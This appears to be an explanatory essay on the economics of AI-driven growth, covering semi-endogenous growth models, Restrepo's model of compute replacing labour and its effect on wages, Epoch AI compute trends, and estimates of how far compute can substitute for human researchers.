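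A tenfold increase in research effort is plausible. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That stock had been doubling about every ten months for six years. Information-processing equipment takes up less than 2 percent of American GDP, so spending on it could rise a good deal before the size of the economy limited it. A burst of research could also have a permanent effect if it led to machines that can produce goods without people.

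β might be lower for machines. Human researchers have separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas a larger computer can be one well-connected system, so doubling the input might produce less duplicated effort. The quality of researchers matters too. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as more people have entered the field, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are. Correcting for this, they put λ/β at three-fifths instead of one-third. A company could avoid this decline by running many copies of its best AI system. Even so, three-fifths is too low for research alone to produce a singularity. Full automation would raise long-run growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times the rate of population growth.

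Aghion and colleagues separate two reasons why ideas might be getting harder to find. People may have to learn more and more before they can add anything, a burden that an AI system able to absorb far more knowledge might escape. Or researchers may have already found the easiest ideas, in which case AI would be better at searching but would have fewer ideas left to find. An estimate of β from human research mixes both causes, so it can't establish what β would be for machines. Some fields, including chip design, have a much lower β than the economy as a whole, and they may behave quite differently when machines take over their research.

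### Automating production as well

Jones's model of research leaves people to make all the goods. If machines help with that too, a discovery pays for more than one round of new capital, just as in Zeira's original model. Let α_R be the share of research tasks that machines perform and α_G their share of the tasks in producing goods. One percent more ideas eventually leads to 1/(1−α_G) percent more capital, and the growth rate of ideas becomes

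g = n/(β − α_R/(1−α_G)).

Balanced growth is now impossible once α_R/(1−α_G) reaches β. If machines make no goods, α_G is zero and the condition reduces to Jones's. If machines do at least some research, the fraction grows without limit as α_G approaches 1, so it eventually passes any finite β. Enough automation of production therefore makes balanced growth impossible, however hard ideas are to find.

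For a β of 3, the thresholds are as follows.

| Share of research by machines | Share of goods production by machines at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 25% | 92% |
| 10% | 97% |

Aghion and colleagues' original proof of this condition contained an error, which Trammell found and repaired. Jones (2026) later posted a shorter proof, by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*. This proof uses the "loop gain", which is the product of two effects. A 1 percent increase in ideas raises capital by 1/(1−α_G) percent, and a 1 percent increase in capital raises ideas by α_R/β percent. If the loop gain is above 1, each trip around the loop produces a larger increase than the one before.

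Suppose β is 3 and machines do a third of production and 30 percent of research. A 1 percent increase in ideas then produces 1.5 percent more capital, which produces only 0.15 percent more ideas, so the feedback dies away. If machines instead did 90 percent of production and half of research, the same 1 percent increase would lead to a further 1.67 percent increase in ideas, and growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

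Trammell and Korinek also consider what happens if machines take over production while research goes on as before. Once machines can do every task, output is

Y = A · K,

and the economy no longer runs short of workers as it adds capital. A factory that runs without people can supply the parts for a second one, and the second adds as much to output as the first did. Ideas get harder to find as their number grows, but machines don't get harder to build in this way. Capital alone can then keep the economy growing at a steady rate, and improvements in A raise the rate itself.

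If the economy invests a share s of its output and a share δ (delta) of its capital wears out each year, output grows at

s · A − δ + growth rate of A.

Suppose a machine produces 0.4 times its own value each year (A = 0.4), the economy invests 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Without new ideas, the economy grows by 3 percent a year. If new ideas raise A by 1 percent a year, growth starts at 4 percent, reaches 12 percent after about 70 years and 28 percent after about 140. The doubling time falls from 17 years to 6 and then to 2.5. Machines that could copy themselves quickly would have a much higher A from the start, so growth would be faster throughout.

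Land and other natural resources would slow this process because nobody can build more of them. Trammell and Korinek put the share of output that goes to these resources at less than 5 percent. If machines did everything else, capital's share would rise from about 33 to 95 percent, and Zeira's multiplier 1/(1−α) would rise from 1.5 to 20. With a constant population and A still growing by 1.2 percent a year, growth would rise from 1.8 to 24 percent a year without any increase in the flow of new ideas, and the doubling time would fall from 38 years to about 3.

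People might respond to faster growth by saving less, which would leave less money for new machines. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving would not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. They also point out that rising wages can lead to full automation even if machines don't improve, because a robot that is too expensive to replace a worker today can become worth buying once wages have risen enough. This argument assumes that someone can build machines for every task at some price, and it doesn't establish when full automation would happen. For now, capital and labour still complement each other, so adding machines alone soon leads to a shortage of people to work with them.

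In one special case, rapid growth wouldn't require full automation of production. If machines could build other machines without human help, the capital stock could grow quickly while people kept a constant share of the work in making consumer goods. Consumption would grow more slowly than capital, but still much faster than today. Trammell and Korinek regard this case as narrow because it requires an elasticity of substitution between machines and workers of exactly 1 in making consumer goods. If the elasticity were lower, a shortage of workers would limit consumption however many machines there were.

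### If there is a best possible idea

A singularity requires ideas that can raise productivity without limit. Jones considers the alternative that there is a best possible technology, with productivity Ā. Machines that automate both research and production would reach it in finite time. After that, output would be

Y = Ā · K,

and would grow in proportion to capital. Growth would stop accelerating, but it wouldn't stop. In the example above, suppose the best machine can produce 1.6 times its own value each year. With the same investment and wear, growth levels off at 27 percent a year, and output doubles every two and a half years or so for as long as there is material to build with.

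Jones says this sounds like a science fiction plot in which machines invent everything that can be invented and then fill the universe with copies of themselves. Physical limits would presumably stop the expansion at some point, but the equation leaves them out.

If people still make the goods, however, output at the best technology is Ā times the number of workers. Income per person therefore rises until machines have found the last useful idea, then stops rising permanently. Finding ideas faster would bring income to its final level sooner without changing that level.

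### A century of better research tools

Jones raises an objection to his own model. Scientists have been automating research for at least a hundred years, and the results include lasers, computers and the internet. If α rose during that time, growth should have risen too, but American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year.

One reply is that growth would have slowed without the new tools, though Jones notes that nobody can observe what would have happened. Jones and Tonetti have since tried to estimate a similar counterfactual for production, in which American businesses automated no new tasks after 1950 but the machines they already used kept improving. By their estimate, businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023.

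That figure supports the reply only indirectly, because it covers all business tasks, not just research. It is also sensitive to its assumptions. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and the loss falls to 57 percent if the elasticity is 0.1. Their main explanation for the loss is that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation proceeded at half the pace that ChatGPT reported, this minimum would fall to 0.1 points, and most of the effect could disappear.

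A second reply depends on the pace of automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides by Jones (2025), returns to the version of the model in which tasks cannot easily replace one another. If a hundred researchers share a hundred tasks, and machines take over a tenth of the tasks that people still do each year, the number of researchers per remaining task rises from 1 to 1.11 after one year and to 1.23 after two. This ratio grows by 11 percent every year, so steady automation adds a constant amount to growth. The familiar 2 percent growth rate may already include this contribution. For growth to rise, machines would have to take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year than they used to, and Jones thinks recent progress in AI makes that possible.

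In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but expects that the tasks hardest to automate will delay the gains.

Some economists explain the steady growth of the past century without assuming that a shortage of researchers held it back. Research may have a maximum speed, however many researchers there are, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Profits could also limit its speed, because an invention earns its inventor money only until somebody comes up with a better one. If machines made inventions arrive faster, each would earn money for a shorter time, and firms would have less reason to pay for them. Aghion and colleagues construct an example in which automating part of the research process slows growth.

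The data do not clearly favour Jones's explanation over these. Bloom and colleagues showed that single products take more and more research to improve. But the online essay *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that when a product gets too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with one that has more room for progress. Research across the whole economy would then not be getting harder in the way Jones's model requires. The essay also raises the concern that the effective altruism community, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good, has relied too much on the semi-endogenous view, partly because Jones shares the community's interest in AI and the long-term future.

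This dispute matters more for automating research than for automating production. Trammell and Korinek find that if such a limit kept technology improving at a constant rate, automating research would do little for long-run growth. Automating production would still make growth accelerate, because machines could build more machines even if ideas didn't arrive any faster.

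## Would output then rise in step with the quantity of compute?

Once machines can produce goods as well as ideas, the size of the economy may depend mainly on how many machines it has. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo studies an economy in which computers can do every kind of work. He finds that output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, while wages level off. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

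### Two ways to do the same work

In Restrepo's model, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of work that people do. An economy can have this knowledge and still lack the compute to use it widely. For each kind of work,

amount of work = people + compute/c,

where c is the compute needed to replace one person. Bookkeeping might have a low c and psychotherapy a very high one. AGI exists once c is finite for every kind of work.

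For physical work such as plumbing, Restrepo counts energy as part of compute and assumes that computers can control the necessary machines. For therapy, he argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. A patient might accept an AI therapist that was as good as the best in the world, knew her perfectly and was available at any hour. Such a system could be far too expensive to use, but c would still be finite.

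He also assumes that compute grows without limit. The world's computers could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ more recently. He cites an estimate that the total could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow forever unless the amount of that work does too, or each extra hour of it becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and national security. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while the amount of that work and the value of each extra hour of it both stay bounded. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

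This definition of a bottleneck is wider than the usual one. In Zeira's formula, a chair maker can keep raising output with a fixed amount of sanding, but an extra hour of sanding becomes ever more valuable as output rises. Sanding therefore counts as a bottleneck for Restrepo, even though it never stops growth.

He proves that computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. The theory of comparative advantage might suggest otherwise, since two countries can gain by each specialising in what it does relatively best. But suppose people did all the nursing and computers grew all the food. Compute grows every year and the number of people doesn't, so the supply of food would keep growing while the amount of nursing stayed the same. Eventually, the economy would gain more from moving some compute into nursing than from growing more food.

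### Why compute and people add up

To see how this changes the economy, suppose there are 100 workers and two kinds of work, farming and nursing. Output is the square root of the product of farming work and nursing work, so the economy needs both. Replacing one worker takes 1 unit of compute in farming and 4 units in nursing.

Without any compute, 50 people farm, 50 nurse, and output is 50. The first computers go into farming, and by the time there are 100 units of compute, everybody has moved into nursing. As compute grows further, food becomes plentiful and nurses become more valuable. At 400 units, it starts to pay to use compute for nursing too. From then on a nurse is worth exactly 4 units of compute, because that is what it would take to do her work. The 100 nurses together are worth 400 units, and the formula for output becomes

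output = ¼ · (compute + 400).

| Compute | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 9 |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1 |

Before this point, compute and people multiply each other's effect, and a shortage of either holds output back. Afterwards they simply add up. Restrepo shows that the same thing happens with any number of tasks, and however the tasks combine, as long as doubling all work doubles output. In the long run

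Y = v · (C + H),

where C is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and v is the output from one unit of compute. Any supplementary work that people keep for themselves adds a further amount, which is limited. Since C grows and H doesn't, output ends up growing at the same rate as compute, even if nobody has another new idea.

### What happens to wages

A worker in this economy earns the value of the compute she saves, which is v times c. Wages don't fall to zero when a computer can do the job, because the computer could be used for something else, but they do stop rising, however rich the economy becomes.

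The cost of compute also limits pay for supplementary work. Suppose that replacing a hotel pianist would take 200 dollars' worth of compute an hour, and guests are willing to pay 50 dollars an hour for live music. The hotel keeps the pianist only because she costs less than the compute. If her pay rose above 200 dollars an hour, the hotel would replace her.

Because wages stay flat while output grows, the labour share falls towards zero. It can't be higher than H/(C + H). A rough estimate of how far away this is can start from Restrepo, who values a person at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, which makes eight billion people worth between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. That stock would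 have to grow between 500-fold and 500,000-fold before compute matched people. At the recent pace of about 2.5-fold a year this would take 7 to 14 years, but that pace depends on a rise in spending that can't last. The estimate also assumes software as efficient as a human brain at every kind of work.

Most income would go to whoever owns the compute. At the end of 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Restrepo suggests either redistributing the gains through a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

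An older model, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), has a worse outcome for workers. It describes an economy in which computers first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage and eventually do most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the pace at which computing improves, which Hanson put at about 40 percent, and the doubling time falls from 16 years to less than two. Wages rise at first, because cheaper computers make people more productive at the jobs they still have, but later they can fall as fast as computer prices. If a computer that can replace a bookkeeper costs 30 dollars an hour and its price halves every 1.7 years, the bookkeeper can earn only about 50 cents an hour ten years later.

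Wages hold steady in Restrepo's model because an extra unit of compute always adds the same amount of output. If land or another resource were scarce, each extra unit would add less than the one before, and wages would fall too. Restrepo accepts that scarce resources could make workers worse off, though he thinks AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

### Whether workers gain on the way there

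Restrepo proves that, without such scarce resources, total wages never fall below their level before any automation. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce as much as they used to.

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that this is the wrong comparison because today's economy is already partly automated. Workers could lose from moving to full automation even if partial and full automation both leave them better off than no automation.

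The farming and nursing example supports them. Suppose computers can farm, but nobody knows how to make them nurse until the economy has 4,000 units of compute. With so much food and only 100 nurses, output is 632 and each nurse earns 3.2. When somebody finds the missing algorithm, output jumps to 1,100, but 4 units of compute can now do a nurse's work, so her wage drops to 1. That is still twice what workers earned before computers, but less than a third of what nurses earned just before the discovery.

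Restrepo himself describes this possibility. If compute is the scarce factor, computers take over tasks gradually, as in the table above, and total wages rise along the way. If algorithms are the scarce factor, computers can take over a task as soon as somebody works out how to automate it, and the people who did it can lose a large part of their income at once. In the real economy, compute will probably be scarce for some tasks and algorithms for others. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. This suggests that compute is the scarce factor for jobs that AI can already do, but it is little evidence about jobs that AI can't do yet.

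Thompson and colleagues also doubt that people would receive the wages in Restrepo's model if a few shareholders became rich enough to dominate politics. Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which everyone earns what they add to output, so his result is not evidence against this concern.

### What compute may be unable to replace

The linear formula holds only if computers can do all bottleneck work. Thompson and colleagues give sport as a likely exception, because people watch athletes partly for their human struggle. They don't think sport alone would matter much, since output could keep growing with a fixed number of athletes. Most of Restrepo's results require only a weaker kind of AGI, which could do just enough kinds of work for output to grow without limit.

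A more serious problem is that people spend a larger share of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. Restrepo's production function leaves out this shift because it assumes that people with twice the income want twice as much of everything. If richer people mainly want services performed by other people, work that looks supplementary today could become a bottleneck.

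In the example, suppose patients never accept a computer as a nurse. Output is then 10 times the square root of compute, so four times as much compute only doubles output. Compute growing by 30 percent a year gives output growth of 15 percent. The labour share stays at 50 percent, and wages grow as fast as output. Growth is still rapid because nursing and farming can partly replace each other. If they couldn't, the fixed number of nurses would eventually stop output from rising.

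Thompson and colleagues raise a similar objection about rare earth minerals and other materials that neither people nor computers can make. These could slow growth only slightly. If natural resources have a fixed 5 percent share of output, the upper figure that Trammell and Korinek give, output grows 95 percent as fast as compute. As with nursing, the scarce input limits growth much more if other inputs can't easily replace it.

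Cost may delay automation even where nothing else prevents it. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that, for tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also cite ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules. By August 2025, AI companies had increased spending per task more than a thousandfold, but the best AI system scored 16 percent, compared with 62 percent for the average person.

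Test scores from August 2025 are a poor guide to current models, and the price of AI has been falling by much more than half each year. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly. These figures cover only the cost of running the model. A bakery that wants a computer to spot burnt loaves also has to pay for cameras and for someone to install them and connect them to the oven, and there is no reason to expect those costs to fall ninefold a year.

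### Letting compute do the research

Restrepo also considers an economy in which computers do scientific work. He uses the same equation for ideas as Jones. Ideas then grow at 1/β times the growth rate of compute. Output benefits twice, because there is more compute to produce goods and better ideas make each unit of it more productive:

growth of output = growth of compute · (1 + 1/β).

With a β of 3 and compute growing by 30 percent a year, ideas grow by 10 percent and output by 40 percent. If society used all its compute for production, output would grow by 30 percent. If it used all of it for science and left production to people, output would grow by 10 percent.

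Restrepo also works out how much compute should go to science. If people discount the future by 2 percent a year, and a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to them at any income, the best long-run share in this example is 24 percent. A society that starts with less knowledge than its compute could support should give science a larger share at first, because early discoveries make all later production more efficient.

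Growth in this model is fast but steady, with no singularity. That result depends on Restrepo's assumption that compute grows at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the rest of the economy. In reality, companies buy compute with part of what the economy produces, so if computers did all the work, better ideas would also make compute grow faster. Growth would then keep speeding up, as it does in Trammell and Korinek's case where machines can do every task.

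Thompson and colleagues also want the model to explain where compute comes from, but they worry about the opposite outcome. If chips and algorithms improve too slowly, building more computers might stop being worthwhile long before computers could do everything.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. In November 2026 it estimated that this total was growing 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

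The total stock of AI compute has grown at a similar pace, about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (January 2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a more recent figure of 2.6-fold growth in one year.

Compute can grow because companies spend more on chips or because each dollar buys more computing. Epoch AI divided the performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent). The ratio barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

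If compute grows 2.5-fold and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must grow 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's spending data give a similar figure, though the periods don't match exactly. The quarterly data show that companies spent a total of about 39 billion dollars on AI chips in 2023, 120 billion in 2024 and 196 billion in 2025, so spending rose 1.6-fold from 2024 to 2025.

| Source of growth in new compute | Yearly factor | Continuous growth rate (percent a year) |
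|---|---|---|
| More spending | 1.7 | 52 |
| More computing per dollar | 1.49 | 40 |
| Total | 2.5 | 92 |

So more than half of the growth comes from rising spending, which has to level off as a share of GDP. Epoch AI puts total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If this grew 1.7-fold each year, it would equal all of last year's world output within nine years. Once spending can grow only as fast as GDP, compute growth falls from 92 percent a year to about 43 percent, assuming that GDP grows by 3 percent a year and chips keep improving at the recent rate.

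The compute used to train the leading models depends even more on spending. This compute grows fivefold a year, while the cost of training grows 3.5-fold. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the rest of the world for a while by buying a larger share of the world's chips, but that share also has a limit.

### Compute in place of population

If computers did all the research, the growth rate of research compute would replace population growth, n, in Jones's formula for long-run growth, λσn/β. New compute is growing by 92 percent a year. If β is 3 and λ and σ are both 1, ideas would grow by 31 percent a year and double every 2.3 years, as long as compute kept growing by 92 percent a year.

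The long-run rate is lower, because spending on compute can't outgrow GDP forever. Call the yearly growth in computing per dollar h. If people still make all the goods, GDP grows at g + n, where g is the growth rate of ideas. Research compute can then grow at

g + n + h.

On a balanced growth path with λ equal to 1, research effort has to grow at βg to keep up with the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Setting the two equal gives

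g = (n + h)/(β − 1).

If β is 3, the population is constant and h is 30 percent, ideas and GDP grow by 15 percent a year, and the doubling time is 4.6 years. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1 and the formula becomes g = λ(n + h)/(β − λ). With a λ of 0.5, growth falls to 6 percent a year and the doubling time rises to about 12 years.

| h (percent a year) | Growth, λ = 1 (percent) | Doubling time (years) | Growth, λ = 0.5 (percent) | Doubling time (years) |
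|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 28 | 1 | 69 |
| 10 | 5 | 14 | 2 | 35 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.9 | 4 | 17 |
| 30 | 15 | 4.6 | 6 | 12 |
| 40 | 20 | 3.5 | 8 | 8.7 |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. They depend on four assumptions: computers do all research, a constant share of GDP goes to research compute, β is the same for machines as for people, and h never changes. They also leave out improvements in AI software, which would add to effective compute. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms were worth a 22,000-fold increase in training compute between 2014 and 2023, compared with 45-fold from better hardware.

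Almost all of the growth in the table comes from h. In the earlier example with a β of 3, replacing every researcher with machines barely raised long-run growth, because a dollar bought the same amount of machinery every year. Cheaper computing also speeds up the adjustment. With λ equal to 1 and h at 30 percent, if ideas are growing by 1 percent a year when computers take over research, growth gets halfway to 15 percent in about nine years.

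An h of 30 percent is in line with the longer record. Epoch AI earlier found that computing per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for the graphics chips typically used in machine learning research and every 3 years for the most powerful ones, which corresponds to continuous growth of 33 and 23 percent a year. The more recent figure of 49 percent a year (40 percent in continuous terms) covers only three years and one very successful generation of chips. It also leaves out electricity and buildings, which may not get cheaper as quickly. But it relies on the performance listed by manufacturers and may miss some practical gains. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as the raw computing power of the chips.

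The formula treats h as given, but chips improve only through research. Jones's estimate of β for chips is 0.2, so keeping h at 30 percent would require chip research to grow by about 6 percent a year. Research compute in the illustration grows by 45 percent a year, which would be more than enough. But that β is based on transistor counts, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms. Thompson and colleagues show that the performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, 29 percent from 2004 to 2008 and 8 percent from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have done better because they perform many calculations at once, but they face the same physical limits.

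If computing per dollar grew by 30 percent a year for a century, a dollar would buy about ten trillion times as much computing as it does now. If that rate instead fell to 8 percent, as it was from 2008 to 2013, output in the illustration would grow by about 4 percent a year and double every 18 years. With no further improvement in chips and a constant population, output growth would gradually fall to zero, even if computers did all the research.

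## What evidence is there that compute can stand in for researchers?

The growth rates above assume that computers do all the research. In AI research, compute can help people run more experiments by training and testing experimental models, or it can run AI systems that write code or suggest ideas in place of a person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the word "compute" only for the part that runs automated researchers. Most statistical estimates cover years when AI systems could do little research, so they measure how well more experiments make up for fewer people. Evidence about AI systems doing researchers' work is much more recent.

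### An estimate from computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson made what seems to be the first direct estimate, in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. They collected 151 deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021. Each model either named what a photograph shows or found the separate objects in it. Researchers report accuracy on these tasks in a standard way, and many of their papers give enough detail to work out how much compute the training took.

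They measured each model's progress over the typical model of its time by adding the natural logarithms of two factors, the one by which accuracy rose and the one by which errors fell. Raising accuracy from 80 to 90 percent scores 0.81, because it halves the errors, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent scores 0.41.

Human capital was harder to measure, since a brilliant doctoral student may not have any citations yet. The measure came from a neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning papers. The network compressed facts about each paper's authors, such as their earlier publications, grants and institutions, into a single number representing the team's human capital. It then used that number to predict how often other researchers would cite the paper and the quality of the journal that would publish it. On papers the network had not seen, the number explained more than 55 percent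 of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations. It still misses any skill that doesn't lead to citations.

They then fitted a formula in which the rate of progress is proportional to

C^c · S^p,

where C is compute, S is the team's human capital, and c and p are the powers to estimate. A separate factor for each year stands for the ideas that everyone could already use.

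| Task | Power of compute (c) | Power of human capital (p) | Implied compute share of research spending (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming images | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 | 29–31 |
| Finding objects | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 | 41–44 |
| Both together | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 34–37 |

In the combined figures for both tasks, doubling compute speeds up progress by 11 to 13 percent, and doubling human capital by 21 to 23 percent. A team that lost half its human capital would need three to four times as much compute to keep its pace.

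The last column assumes that a laboratory divides its budget between compute and salaries to get the most research. It moves money to whichever adds more per dollar until another dollar of either would add the same amount. Its spending on each is then proportional to that input's exponent, which puts compute's share between 29 and 44 percent. In most American science and engineering, equipment accounts for less than 20 percent of spending.

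The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution, ε, of exactly 1. Compute can then make up for a smaller team but not for having no team, because zero human capital gives zero progress. Besiroglu and colleagues tested this assumption by adding a term that depends on ε, and their estimates clustered tightly around 1. Their test relies on an approximation that is accurate only when ε is close to 1, so it is weaker evidence against values far from 1.

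### From two vision tasks to all research

They then asked what would happen if all American research came to depend on compute as much as vision research does. In their growth model, long-run productivity growth is

g = n · (c + p)/(β − c).

This is Jones's formula n/(β − α) without the assumption that the two powers add up to 1. The values of β (0.5) and p (0.4) come from earlier studies, and c is set to match compute's share of spending in vision research. With population growth of 1 percent a year, productivity then grows by 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year, compared with an American average of 1.2 percent from 1948 to 2021. It would double in about 30 years instead of 58.

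This projection is much less certain than the estimates behind it. The figures for naming images alone give growth of 1.6 to 1.8 percent, and those for finding objects give 3.1 to 3.9 percent. Using the estimated powers instead of only their ratio gives 1.2 to 1.5 percent for both tasks together. The result also depends on a β of 0.5, far below Jones's estimate of 3 for the whole economy. With a β of 3, raising the equipment share from 15 percent to its level in vision research would increase long-run growth by about 40 percent instead of doubling it, and the starting rate would be much lower.

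There are some good reasons to think the results apply beyond vision. Deep learning systems in different fields share most of their methods, and performance improves with scale in a similar way for images, language, mathematics and video. But vision researchers have unusually large collections of labelled pictures. Extra compute may help less in a field where data are scarce, such as protein research, where each structure is expensive to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues reply that companies will pay to collect or simulate the data when a problem is valuable enough. Companies can't always do the same for experiments, though. A vision experiment runs entirely on a computer, while a new drug has to be tested in cells, animals and people.

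The data have flaws that could push the estimates either way. Researchers who report their compute may also be the ones who use it best, which would exaggerate its effect. The figures also cover only the final training of each model and leave out trial runs, an error that tends to make the effect look smaller. Every model in the data had human authors, so the study measures how much compute helped people, not what it could do without them.

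### Fifty years of papers and patents

Data over a longer period suggest a smaller role for compute. The numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years, while computing power has doubled about every two. If compute alone produced research, papers would have doubled every two years as well. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk explain the gap with the exponent of 0.2 on compute mentioned earlier. Each doubling of compute multiplies output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so output takes five doublings of compute, or ten years, to double.

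The exponent of 0.2 on capital comes from income shares, not from fitting the curve. Employees of research organisations in the United States receive about 80 percent of the value those organisations add. In a competitive market, each input's share of income equals its exponent, which leaves 0.2 for capital. The simple explanation leaves out growth in the number of researchers, but the full calculation includes it. If that number grew by 3 percent a year, output would double in a little over seven years.

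Other measures of progress have grown faster than the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index of AI performance from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, and it doubled every two and a half to three years. AI research's share of all computing has probably risen, though they had assumed it was constant. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. If AI researchers' compute grew faster than computing as a whole, a power of 0.2 fits the faster measures better.

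### Inside AI companies

AI companies have more compute than anyone else, so they are the obvious place to look for substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more a company increases its compute per researcher in response to such a change, the higher ε is.

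Two versions of this test gave opposite answers. The first used the raw quantity of compute and found an ε of 2.58, which means that compute replaced people easily. The second counted the experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and found an ε of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that compute couldn't replace people at all.

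The same facts can produce both estimates. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, and a company starts to use a hundred times as much compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by the square of the price change, so ε appears to be 2. But suppose the company's largest model also takes a hundred times as much compute to train as before. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much relative to pay, yet the company still runs the same number per researcher, so ε appears to be 0.

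Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to think they can't. It attributes 88 percent of its estimated gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations, the switch to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more compute the larger the model is, so experiments on small models alone would have shown much less benefit.

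The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, are too few to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first estimate is also fragile, since calculating the price of compute differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings inconclusive.

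The disagreement matters a great deal if AI systems can add to the number of researchers. Suppose a company spends equally on researchers and experiments, then gets many more researchers but no more compute for experiments.

| ε | Research effort with 10 times as many researchers (before = 1) | With 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

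A thousandfold increase in the number of researchers is conceivable if they are software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, a day. AI models produce about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes them up to eight hours, or one working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Trammell and Korinek's comparison with the human brain gave a similar figure, 10 million, for all of Nvidia's chips. But both calculations assume that AI can do an expert's work, and token counts don't measure how much of that work the models complete.

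The split of spending gives another clue. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites an estimate that compute has a weight of about 0.67 in OpenAI's research, roughly twice its share in the vision studies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking compute's share of research spending, because it should rise as AI systems take over work from people. But the share could also rise because experiments are getting larger, so it helps to separate compute used to train models from compute used to run them.

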